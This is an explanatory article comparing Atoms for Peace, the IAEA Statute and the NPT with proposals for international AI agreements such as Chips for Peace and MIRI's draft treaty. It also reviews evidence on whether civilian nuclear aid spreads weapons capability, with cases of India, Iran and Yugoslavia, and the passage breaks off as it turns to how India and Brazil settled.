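# Atoms for Peace and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for AI

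## What the nuclear bargain exchanged, and the AI proposals modelled on it

US president Dwight D. Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The name also covers the American programme of civilian nuclear aid that grew out of the proposal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and check that states did not use it to make weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. States without nuclear weapons that join the treaty agree not to acquire them and to accept inspection. In exchange, they receive access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks.

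Several writers have proposed a version of the nuclear bargain for artificial intelligence, in which countries would accept limits on the AI they build in exchange for advanced computer chips or AI services. Whether the model fits depends partly on which version of the nuclear bargain is used, because its terms changed a good deal between 1953 and 1970.

### Eisenhower's pool of fissile material

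A nuclear weapon needs fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium). Reactors run on related materials, so material supplied for one purpose can be turned to the other. In *Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, contribute uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an international agency under the UN. The agency would store and guard the material, and allocate it to agriculture, medicine and, in particular, electricity for the "power-starved areas of the world".

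Eisenhower gave the Atoms for Peace speech a year after the United States tested its first hydrogen device. The explosion, which the Eisenhower Library puts at ten megatons, destroyed the island where the device stood. He told the Assembly that the American atomic monopoly had ended several years earlier and that the knowledge would spread to other states, "possibly all others". Secrecy was therefore a poor long-term defence. He gave four aims for any plan he would submit to Congress: to encourage research into peaceful uses, to begin reducing the destructive power of the stockpiles, to show that the great powers put human aspirations before armaments, and to open a new channel for talks.

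The second, more ambitious aim was to reverse the arms race. David Fischer, a diplomat who spent most of his career at the IAEA, called this the agency's chief intended purpose in his 1987 essay *Looking back*. Contributions to the pool would draw down American and Soviet stocks until neither side had enough for a surprise knock-out blow. Equal contributions would have weakened the Soviet Union more, since the United States held far more weapons, but Eisenhower left the ratios to private talks. *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon* (Davenport 2022), a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the IAEA, also describes the pool as a way to limit a future Soviet arsenal. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and her co-author add a more self-interested motive, because the programme reinforced American technological leadership and helped contain Soviet influence.

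Eisenhower saw a practical advantage in being able to start the uranium pool without a worldwide inspection system, on which the powers had failed to agree. A recipient can weigh a delivery of uranium without searching the country that sent it. But he also expected the first contributions to be small, and small contributions would have left both arsenals nearly intact.

The pool was never created. According to Davenport, the United States dropped the idea of a joint Soviet-American stockpile during the negotiations over the agency. The IAEA Statute, the agency's founding document, made contributions voluntary. Article IX lets members offer whatever quantities of fissile material "they deem advisable" and keep the material in their own stores until the agency calls for it. By 1957, Fischer writes, competitive nuclear power was much further off than Eisenhower had imagined and there was a glut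 of nuclear material, so the agency would have found few customers even if it had held a stockpile.

The United States instead gave nuclear aid to countries directly, under bilateral agreements and its own safeguards (the accounting and inspection meant to keep nuclear material in peaceful use). *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007) reports that the United States had such agreements with 42 countries by the end of 1959. The agency also lost its expected role as a clearing-house for technical knowledge, because a 1955 UN conference in Geneva had revealed almost all the secrets of civilian nuclear technology.

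### The IAEA's double task

The IAEA's Statute came into force on 29 July 1957. Article II requires the agency to try to "accelerate and enlarge" atomic energy's contribution to peace, health and prosperity worldwide. The agency must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that assistance it provides or oversees does not further any military purpose.

The second task covers assistance that the agency provides, requests or supervises. It extends to a state's other nuclear activities only if the state, or the parties to a supply agreement, ask the agency to apply safeguards. Within that scope, the agency has strong powers on paper. Under Article XI, a state that wants help with a project must promise not to use the help for any military purpose and must accept safeguards on the project. Article XII gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for the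 material. If they find a breach, the Board of Governors, the agency's executive body, reports it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. If the state does not correct the breach, the Board may cut off assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment.

In practice, safeguards lagged well behind the text. The Board approved the first safeguards agreement, for a small Japanese reactor, in January 1959, over vigorous opposition from several members. The Soviet Union compared safeguards to a spider's web for catching developing countries. The Board's 1961 rules required at least a week's notice of each routine inspection and let the host government choose the inspectors' port of entry and route. The first inspection took place in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway.

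The IAEA safeguards system grew after 1963, when the Soviet Union switched to supporting it. Fischer notes that India and other developing countries accepted safeguards only once it became clear that they could not get American civilian technology without them. This is some evidence that the offer of technology persuaded countries to accept safeguards, at least where they could not easily get the technology elsewhere.

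### The terms of the treaty

The NPT widened what recipients had to promise. Most of the bargain is in six of the eleven articles of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

Under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear-weapon states agree not to transfer nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states agree not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Nothing a state does after that date can change which group it belongs to, and some governments refused to accept this.

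Article III provides for inspection by requiring each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, whether or not a foreign supplier provided it. The treaty places no comparable requirement on the nuclear-weapon states. The article's second paragraph allows exporters to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if safeguards cover the material concerned. It does not require the buyer to have joined the treaty, so a state could stay outside, keep the option of building weapons and still import under safeguards.

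Article IV sets out what states get in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. It recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided that a state respects Articles I and II. All parties also undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for the needs of developing areas. The article sets no quantities, prices or budget. Article V went further for peaceful nuclear explosions, which then seemed promising. It promised non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits at a charge that excluded research costs, while Article I barred the transfer of the devices themselves. Some of the AI proposals similarly separate access to a service from access to the technology behind it.

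Article VI commits every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline and requires no reductions. The duties of non-nuclear-weapon states are more specific. For example, each must have its safeguards agreement in force within eighteen months of starting negotiations on it.

Article X lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The state must say what those events are, but the article does not oblige it to give back reactors, fuel or training that it obtained as a member. The treaty also lists no penalties for breach, which come instead from the IAEA Statute and the Security Council. Davenport reports that the states negotiating safeguards in the 1970s expected exposure, loss of technical cooperation and the threat of sanctions to be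 enough to deter breaches. These measures later failed to deter Iraq and North Korea.

Nuclear aid began long before the full bargain existed. Eisenhower gave his speech in 1953, the United States had its 42 agreements by 1959, and the NPT entered into force on 5 March 1970. For more than a decade, countries received reactors, fuel and training without having made the promise in Article II. They had accepted safeguards on particular plants and supplies of fuel, but could run other nuclear activities outside them. Whether or not that early aid helped some of them towards weapons, its effects cannot be attributed to the full bargain.

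### The AI versions

The AI proposals use a few technical terms. Compute is computing power, which for advanced AI comes mainly from AI chips, processors specialised for doing very large amounts of arithmetic in parallel. Data centres link thousands of these chips together. Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Running the trained model, known as inference, also needs chips, but far fewer for each use. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and modify it.

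Calls for an "IAEA for AI" became common in mid-2023, when academics, companies and public figures including the UN Secretary-General took up the idea, but they gave few details. The four proposals below are more detailed, and they differ on who must give something up.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its name from Eisenhower's programme, along with the reasoning that a country with a technological lead can use it to set terms. Member states would make three commitments. They would regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, within their own borders. They would share its benefits, with the states that gain most contributing most. And they would work together to stop non-members undercutting the arrangement, chiefly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. Recipients of these benefits could choose among subsidised access to models, help in adapting models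 to local needs, dedicated computing capacity, training and cash. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software.

Under this plan, the leading states would accept the same safety rules as everyone else, whereas the NPT let the nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons and avoid compulsory inspection. O'Keefe also worries that a state might collect chips and model weights as its share of the benefits, then withdraw and keep them, a problem that Article X of the NPT does not address. He offers no settled design that would be generous to recipients and still guard against their leaving, and says the plan's viability may depend on finding one.

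*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) stays closer to the treaty. Its "NPT+" would confine a transformative technology to a small club of major powers. It would combine a non-proliferation regime, agreements or norms among members about use, and economic compensation for excluded states. Those states might use AI through an interface controlled by its owner, without holding the weights. This resembles Article V of the NPT, which offered non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions without giving them the explosive devices.

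The major powers would enforce the agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the NPT worked because those powers made it a pillar of their foreign policy, giving security guarantees to states that complied and threatening states that did not. If they are right, the technology promised in Article IV was only part of what non-nuclear states received, and an AI agreement that offered only chips would give states less than the NPT did. They present NPT+ as the option with the strongest precedent but do not claim that it is the best one. They concede that it would probably entrench a division between haves and have-nots, and that it would be difficult or impossible to set up if advanced AI needed the same chips that ordinary economies depend on.

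*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, made public in 2025) proposes a separate AI counterpart to each of the two nuclear institutions. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access, under a double mandate reworded from Article II of the IAEA Statute. A Secure Chips Agreement would support the agency as the NPT supports the IAEA. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips to any country that did not comply with the agency's safeguards. Only a few producers would need to take part: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

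A country that broke the agreement would lose future supplies until it complied again. Belfield expects this to be effective because chips become outdated quickly, so a country relying on its existing stock would soon fall behind. He also discusses chips that need a regularly renewed digital certificate to keep working, which would let suppliers disable any that were diverted. The agreement would be stricter than the NPT, because Article III of the treaty attaches conditions to the goods, whereas Belfield's rule would shut out any country whose whole system of AI regulation failed the test.

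Belfield thinks China would probably be outside because of general antagonism with the United States, Chinese objections to existing export controls and Western fears of espionage. O'Keefe leaves the question open, but admits that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken his scheme unless China joined. Excluding China would depart from the nuclear precedent. In Davenport's account of the IAEA, the United States and the Soviet Union often cooperated on safeguards, even when relations were otherwise poor. An agreement among allies against a rival looks more like CoCom, the Western export-control committee of the Cold War, and O'Keefe makes the same comparison for the early form of his plan. A weaker arrangement replaced CoCom after the Cold War ended.

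The fourth proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI far beyond human ability would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with present methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Their draft therefore puts the United States and China at the head of a coalition that halts dangerous development and preserves access to existing applications. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so people could go on using it but no one could train another model on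 that scale.

MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the draft traces the draft's first article to Article I of the NPT. Unlike the NPT's nuclear-weapon states, the leading AI states would give up the dangerous technology along with everyone else, but they would keep control of the institution. The United States and China would be the first, and perhaps only, members of an Executive Council that decides by unanimity. Other countries that joined could expect security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and those that held out could face sanctions.

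MIRI's proposed penalties also go well beyond the nuclear ones. Signatories could impose trade restrictions on a state or group trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, carry out limited cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. Withdrawal would take twelve months, during which the other parties could act to ensure that the departing state did not keep the means to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and propose working towards the agreement in stages.

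| Arrangement | Who gives what | Who is left out | What happens to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Non-nuclear-weapon states forgo weapons and accept safeguards; all parties facilitate peaceful technology and pursue disarmament talks | Non-parties, though they can still import under safeguards | Report to the Security Council and possible loss of aid; any party may leave on three months' notice |
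| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | All members regulate frontier AI; the states that gain most share the benefits | Non-members; China's place is open | Expulsion and loss of frontier hardware and software |
| NPT+ (Emery-Xu and colleagues) | States outside the club go without the technology; the club compensates them and follows norms of use | All but a few major powers | Pressure from the major powers |
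| International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | States accept AI safeguards; producers supply advanced chips | Non-compliant states, and probably China | No new chips until it complies |
| Draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | All parties stop large-scale training; existing AI stays available | Non-signatories, which face export controls | Sanctions, then possibly cyber or military action; withdrawal takes twelve months |

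Each of these schemes has to define what a country gives up, which was easier for the treaty's drafters. Article II names an object, a nuclear explosive device, that a state either has or does not have. Hatz and her co-author point out that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material. O'Keefe proposes testing models for specific dangerous capabilities before deployment. Belfield proposes starting with extra scrutiny for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and raising that threshold over time.

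MIRI's lower limit has the opposite problem, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of about three a year on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a training run just under the limit in two years would match what takes roughly 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. They therefore propose restricting research into more efficient training as well, which is hard to reconcile with the NPT's promise to its members of the fullest possible exchange of scientific information.

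Hatz and her co-author would base limits on what models can do instead of on hardware. Under the "if-then commitments" they discuss, development continues until an evaluation finds a capability that the parties have agreed in advance to treat as a trigger. This targets the danger more directly than hardware limits do, but it needs evaluations that rival governments would trust. Hatz and her co-author consider the safety of advanced AI very difficult to verify at present.

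## Whether peaceful aid spreads dangerous capability

The nuclear bargain assumes that a supplier can help a country build reactors without also helping it build a bomb. Critics disputed this early on. In 1966, the writer Leonard Beaton called Atoms for Peace "one of the most inexplicable political fantasies in history" (quoted in Hymans 2011, *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*). AI agreements that reward restraint with chips or models raise the same doubt, since the reward could give a country what it needs to break the agreement.

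### How civilian aid can help a weapons programme

The main obstacle to building a bomb is getting the fissile material, and civilian aid can help a country get it. Foreign training gives the country nuclear physicists and engineers, and a reactor produces plutonium as a by-product of burning uranium. Reactors that use graphite or heavy water to slow down neutrons are generally best for making weapons plutonium, but light-water reactors, the most common type in power stations, also produce plutonium that would work in a bomb. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it.

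Enrichment, the other route to weapons material, raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. The same equipment can enrich uranium slightly for most power reactors or highly for weapons. Enrichment and reprocessing are the sensitive steps of the fuel cycle, the series of processes that makes reactor fuel and handles it after use. A country with power reactors has a reason to ask foreign suppliers for both technologies, and it can cite its right to peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV of the NPT.

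In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) sorts the ways an energy programme could promote proliferation into means, motive and political cover. Trained people and working plants make a weapons programme cheaper. Officials in the nuclear establishment may lobby for weapons to increase their budget or prestige. A declared energy programme also makes it harder for other governments to object to sensitive purchases. If the effect on means is strong, states with energy programmes should be more likely than others to start weapons programmes and to succeed at them. Political cover should affect only their chance of success.

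### India's CIRUS reactor

In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, CIRUS, based on Canada's own NRX reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water. Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium, so India did not need enriched fuel that a foreign supplier could withhold. CIRUS started up in 1960 and, as Toronto Metropolitan University notes in an online exhibition, produced the plutonium for India's first nuclear test.

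According to the National Security Archive, an American research group that publishes declassified documents, Canada's agreement with India contained minimal safeguards and left India largely free to extract plutonium for explosives from the reactor's spent fuel. The IAEA had not yet approved any safeguards agreement, so Canada had no international standard to follow.

India insisted on its freedom to use nuclear technology "for any peaceful purposes", including explosions. The discovery in 1968 that India might be developing a nuclear device unsettled Canadian officials. The US government considered India's plans for a peaceful explosion equivalent to developing a weapons capability. India nonetheless decided on a test in 1972 and exploded the device in the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974.

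India still had to separate the plutonium and design the device, so the analyst Joseph Cirincione, whom Hymans quotes, overstated the case when he said of the Indian bomb, "We basically gave it to them." Henry Sokolski, another critic in Hymans's survey, argues more carefully that nuclear weapons would have spread without Eisenhower's programme, but much later and to fewer countries. India had a large scientific community of its own, so a lack of aid would more plausibly have delayed its bomb than prevented it.

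After the test, suppliers tightened their terms. In *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, Leventhal (2005) argued that the US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act would not have existed without CIRUS and the discovery of America's secret part in supplying its heavy water. From 1978, the United States exported nuclear goods only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, adopted the same condition in 1992. Neither rule took back what India already had, and CIRUS kept running until 2010, thirty-six years after the test.

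### Iran

Iran's nuclear programme also began with American help. The United States supplied the Shah's government with a research reactor, which started up in Tehran in 1967, and work on a power station at Bushehr began in 1975. In the 1970s, the United States also resisted proposals to export enrichment and reprocessing technology to Iran. Miller dates the start of Iran's weapons programme to the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s, when construction at Bushehr had stopped. Iran later bought centrifuge technology from the black-market network of the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan and cited Article IV to defend its enrichment plants. Iran's most dangerous equipment was therefore the kind the United States had tried to withhold, but the civilian programme gave Iran a public reason for wanting it.

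In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged its enrichment plants, except one at Isfahan that Iran had declared but not let the IAEA inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The next month Iran suspended inspectors' access by law until its facilities were secure. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

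By November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to the sites bombed in 2025. In the previous quarter they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr plant, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said that holding Iran responsible meant blaming the victim, according to state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

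Tserkovny (2026) reported in *Iran's Parliament Is Ready to Urgently Formalise the Country's Exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty* that Iran was still a party to the NPT in late November, though members of its parliament had registered bills to leave. An analyst told the German broadcaster DW that Iran gains more by staying in the treaty and limiting inspections than by leaving, because this keeps other governments unsure of its intentions. Inspectors still work at only one plant, a power station that Russia completed and supplies with fuel. They have no access to the enrichment plants, which Iran can run without a foreign supplier.

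### What the statistical studies found

Individual cases cannot show whether aid usually has this effect. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested this using data on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they faced security threats. This held even for help that suppliers thought harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. He supported the statistics with short case studies of India and Pakistan.

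In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow instead studied the IAEA's technical cooperation since 1972, which provides member states with training, equipment and expert help. They found that the projects associated with weapons programmes were those on the fuel cycle, as Miller also notes in his review of the research. If they are right, an agency that wants to help without spreading weapons should worry much more about fuel-cycle projects than about medicine or agriculture.

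Miller looked only at nuclear energy programmes, meaning power reactors in operation or under construction. From 1954 to 2000, countries with a working power reactor had a 0.17 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.25 per cent for the others. When he also counted reactors under construction, the comparison reversed, to 0.51 per cent for countries with an energy programme and 0.20 per cent for those without. Both results depend on very few events, since the 0.17 per cent represents one weapons programme and the 0.51 per cent represents four.

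Wealthy industrial countries are more likely to build nuclear power stations and better able to build bombs, so simply comparing countries with and without nuclear energy programmes can mislead. Miller therefore ran nine statistical models, some of which adjusted for wealth and industrial capacity or for political conditions such as rivalries and alliances. He found no statistically significant effect in any of them, and in seven, countries with energy programmes had lower odds of seeking weapons. When he counted reactors under construction and adjusted for wealth and industrial capacity, countries with energy programmes had 40 per cent higher odds of starting a weapons programme. Industrial capacity mattered far more, multiplying the odds by about seven.

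Miller also compared success rates among states that sought weapons. Four of the nine with an energy programme obtained them, as did three of the eight without one. North Korea is hard to classify, and counting it among the states with a programme would change the figures to five of ten and two of seven. Miller acknowledges that such rare events limit the statistical power of his tests, so his results are better evidence against a strong link than against a modest one.

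### Why power stations may restrain a government

Miller's explanation is that an energy programme makes a bomb technically easier but politically harder. Reactors and foreign purchases give intelligence agencies something to watch. In sixty declassified US assessments of fifteen countries' weapons programmes, analysts underestimated progress 14.8 per cent of the time if the country had an energy programme and 51.5 per cent of the time if it did not. But they also overestimated progress more often when the country had an energy programme, in 48.1 per cent of assessments compared with 15.2 per cent, so they were not much more accurate about those countries overall. The government chose which assessments to declassify, so the sample may also be unrepresentative.

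Among countries that sought weapons, those with an energy programme also faced US sanctions more often, in 29 per cent of years compared with 8.9 per cent for those without one. They had more to lose from sanctions as well. When Miller wrote, thirty-one countries had working nuclear power programmes but only twelve made fuel rods for light-water reactors.

Taiwan felt this pressure in 1977, when its officials met to discuss American demands about its nuclear programme. Most said Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear power would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan and South Korea both abandoned their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, partly because of the threat to their fuel, but also because they feared losing American protection and foreign aid.

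The threat of sanctions did not always work. South Africa's leaders believed they would remain under sanctions because of apartheid even if they stopped their weapons programme. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but waived them when other foreign-policy aims took priority.

### Yugoslavia's lost scientists

Hymans argues that aid can directly weaken a weapons effort by giving scientists more attractive work. He chose Yugoslavia as a difficult test because it received so much help. In 1956 the Soviet Union agreed to build it a 6.5-megawatt heavy-water research reactor and transfer ownership of the fuel with no conditions. The United States later offered a second research reactor and $150,000 worth of equipment for extracting plutonium on an experimental scale. Yugoslav scientists trained in reprocessing in Norway from 1962 and had separated their first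 small quantities of plutonium by 1966.

In 1974 President Josip Broz Tito ordered a weapons project, even though Yugoslavia had recently joined the NPT. The project continued until 1987 but made no real progress. By then the country had lost many of its best nuclear scientists. It had sent 440 scientists abroad for specialised training during the 1950s, and although most returned, many of the most talented stayed in the West. Some had seen that colleagues who went back were not getting jobs that used their training.

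Foreign contacts also changed the choices of those who stayed in Yugoslavia. Secret weapons work would have kept them from publishing and damaged their international reputations. Scientists who could find a job abroad were also freer to criticise the programme.

Hymans does not claim that Yugoslavia would have built a bomb without the aid. He thinks the programme failed mainly because it was badly organised and managed, and that foreign ties sped up its decline. He expects the effect to be strongest in small, badly run programmes, since countries as large as India and China can lose some scientists and still cope. Emigrants can also return with dangerous knowledge, as Khan did after working in the Netherlands.

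### Why the results differ

The statistical studies measure different kinds of help. Fuhrmann counted agreements, and more than twenty countries in his data signed agreements on nuclear power without ever starting to build a power reactor. Miller counted reactors and left out those used only for research. CIRUS was a research reactor, so Miller's measure would miss the type of reactor that made India's plutonium. India still appears in his data as a country with an energy programme because it also built power reactors. Training and research reactors could help states towards a bomb while power stations add little further risk.

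Some disagreement remains. Miller notes that Fuhrmann also separated agreements by type and found that those on nuclear energy were associated with seeking weapons. Hymans reports that Philipp Bleek found no support for Fuhrmann's claim. In some of Bleek's models, aid was associated with a lower chance of acquiring weapons, though he suspected that an unmeasured factor was responsible.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a government that already wants weapons has a reason to seek civilian aid. Sweden founded its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb, then found that relying on American heavy water and fuel made a bomb harder to build. Taiwan and South Korea began building power reactors after they had started weapons programmes. Miller reduced this problem by comparing each year's reactors with weapons decisions in the following year, but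 governments can plan much further ahead. Such planning would make aid look more dangerous than it is, while suppliers refusing to help countries they suspected of wanting weapons would make it look safer.

The type of aid therefore seems to matter more than the amount. The riskiest aid leaves a country able to make fissile material by itself. A power station that runs on imported fuel adds less risk and gives the supplier some influence.

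### What an AI recipient would keep

An AI supplier has a similar choice between access it can withdraw and assets the recipient can keep. This choice is directly relevant to O'Keefe's worry about states that leave and keep their share. The forms of access below are ordered by how much a recipient would normally keep, from least to most.

| Form of access | What the recipient keeps after breaking the agreement | What the supplier can still do |
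|---|---|---|
| Use of a hosted model | Past answers and the skills its people have gained | End access immediately |
| Rented compute | Any results or model weights it has already copied | End access, but not recover the copies |
| Chips on its own soil | The chips, for as long as they work | Refuse replacements and technical support |
| Model weights | A permanent copy that it can modify and pass on | Restrict the supply of chips for running it |

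A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, and users send it requests over the internet. They depend on the supplier, like the operators of a power station that needs imported fuel, but a model's supplier can cut off access more quickly because a reactor can keep running on the fuel it has. The supplier can also monitor requests for signs of misuse, so hosted access offers some of the scrutiny that Miller found in nuclear energy programmes.

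But even a hosted model can spread dangerous knowledge. O'Keefe suggests that would-be makers of biological weapons may lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill gained from experience, and that future models could make up for this by helping them solve problems as they arise. Hymans cites a lack of tacit knowledge as one reason nuclear aid often achieved less than suppliers intended. If a model can provide that knowledge, AI access could spread dangerous capability more easily than a reactor did. The supplier would then have to control both who can use the model and what it helps them do.

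The risk from rented compute depends on what the contract allows. O'Keefe's options include dedicated inference capacity, which would let a country run models without necessarily letting it train them. If the country can train a model and download the weights, the supplier cannot recover them by closing the account, so it would have to limit the size of training runs or keep the finished weights on its own servers.

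Chips in a recipient's own data centre are the closest match to CIRUS, because the supplier hands over the machine and then depends on the recipient to respect the terms of use. But chips lose their value sooner than a reactor does. CIRUS ran for fifty years, while Belfield expects a country without new chips to fall behind quickly. O'Keefe also discusses building controls into the chips to prevent risky uses, but says no one yet knows how well these would withstand an opponent with ample resources.

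Model weights are the hardest to take back because copying them costs almost nothing. A recipient that also had enough chips to run them would keep a working AI system after leaving the agreement. The system would gradually fall behind newer models but would keep any dangerous abilities it had.

The ranking is rough, since a large stock of modern chips could be more dangerous than an old model's weights. A request for chips rather than hosted access also reveals less about a recipient's intentions than a request for enrichment technology did. Small nuclear energy programmes had little economic reason to enrich their own fuel, so requests for the technology raised suspicion. AI chips have many more harmless uses, as O'Keefe notes, and a government might want its own just to protect its citizens' data.

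A country is also likely to value hosted access less because the supplier can cut it off. If its hospitals and tax offices relied on a foreign model, it could lose the service in a dispute unrelated to AI. Taiwan accepted a similar dependence on American nuclear fuel, but it imported more than 80 per cent of its energy and wanted to rely less on oil. A country with other sources of AI has less reason to accept such terms. O'Keefe expects competition from China, which may offer technology with fewer conditions. Miller cites research suggesting that competition led nuclear suppliers to loosen their export standards.

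The threat of a cut-off also works only if the recipient relies on the service, and a cautious government would try not to. An agreement could make hosted access more appealing by allowing suppliers to end it only after an independent body had confirmed a breach. This would better protect recipients from political pressure, but a state that broke the rules could keep using the model during the investigation.

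## Why India and Brazil refused unequal terms

India and Brazil helped negotiate the NPT in Geneva as members of the UN's eighteen-nation disarmament committee, then refused to sign it. When the UN General Assembly commended the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, they were among the 21 countries that abstained. Both wanted nuclear technology from abroad but rejected the terms the treaty attached to it.

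### India's objections

India's position developed after China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. A year later the General Assembly called for a treaty with "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. V. C. Trivedi, who represented India in Geneva, judged the American and Soviet drafts by that standard. He argued that the existing arsenals were a large part of the problem, so the treaty should also make the nuclear powers stop producing weapons. He objected more to limits on civilian technology than to the inequality in weapons. In 1967 he told the Geneva committee that countries like India could tolerate apartheid in nuclear weapons but not "atomic apartheid" in their economic development.

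India also wanted protection against China. In late 1964 Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri raised the idea of a guarantee from the nuclear powers, and in 1967 Indira Gandhi's government sent a senior official, L. K. Jha, to Moscow and Washington to ask for one. The three nuclear powers behind the treaty offered only Security Council Resolution 255 of June 1968, which welcomed their intention to help any non-nuclear member of the treaty that came under nuclear attack or threat. Each of them could still veto action by the Council. India and Brazil were both on the Council that year and abstained on the resolution.

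Thirty years later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, restated the case in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), published a few months after India tested nuclear weapons. The treaty's members had extended it indefinitely in 1995, which in Singh's view made the division between nuclear haves and have-nots permanent. He pointed out that India had two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan, and no ally to protect it. He saw no reason why deterrence should work for Western countries but not for India. Singh was defending a decision his government had already taken, so his article is better evidence of how India justified its weapons than of why it first wanted them.

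The historian George Perkovich gives security a smaller role in *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999) and stresses the ambitions of India's nuclear scientists, domestic politics and the wish to show that a former colony could master the most advanced technology. The timing fits his account, since India first exploded a device in 1974, almost ten years after China's test, and didn't test again for another twenty-four years. A government that feared attack would probably have moved faster, although Jha's mission suggests that the fear was real in the 1960s.

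### Brazil's objections

Brazil had no nuclear-armed neighbour, and its diplomats based their arguments mainly on fairness and development. João Augusto de Araújo Castro, a former foreign minister who became ambassador to Washington, charged that the treaty helped to freeze the distribution of world power. In a 1972 article he compared it to the permanent seats on the Security Council. He argued that both arrangements treated only strong countries as responsible adults, although history gave no reason to think that power made governments prudent.

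Brazil also wanted to keep the option of peaceful nuclear explosions, and it feared depending on foreign fuel. That fear grew in 1974, when the United States stopped guaranteeing enriched uranium for reactors that Brazil planned to build. The next year West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight power reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. American pressure failed to stop the deal, but Brazil got little from it. The German enrichment process never became commercially useful, money ran short in the debt crisis of the 1980s, and Brazil completed only one of the reactors.

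Because IAEA safeguards covered what West Germany supplied, the Brazilian armed forces began a secret parallel programme in the late 1970s that no inspector could visit. The navy developed centrifuges to produce fuel for a submarine, and in 1987 the government announced that Brazil could enrich uranium. The air force dug a deep shaft at its Cachimbo base in the Amazon, apparently for a nuclear test, which President Fernando Collor closed in a public ceremony in 1990. In *Brazil in the Global Nuclear Order* (2021), the historian Carlo Patti traces the pursuit of an independent fuel cycle through successive military and civilian governments. The restrictions slowed Brazil down, but they also gave its officers a reason to develop nuclear technology domestically and in secret.

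### How each country settled

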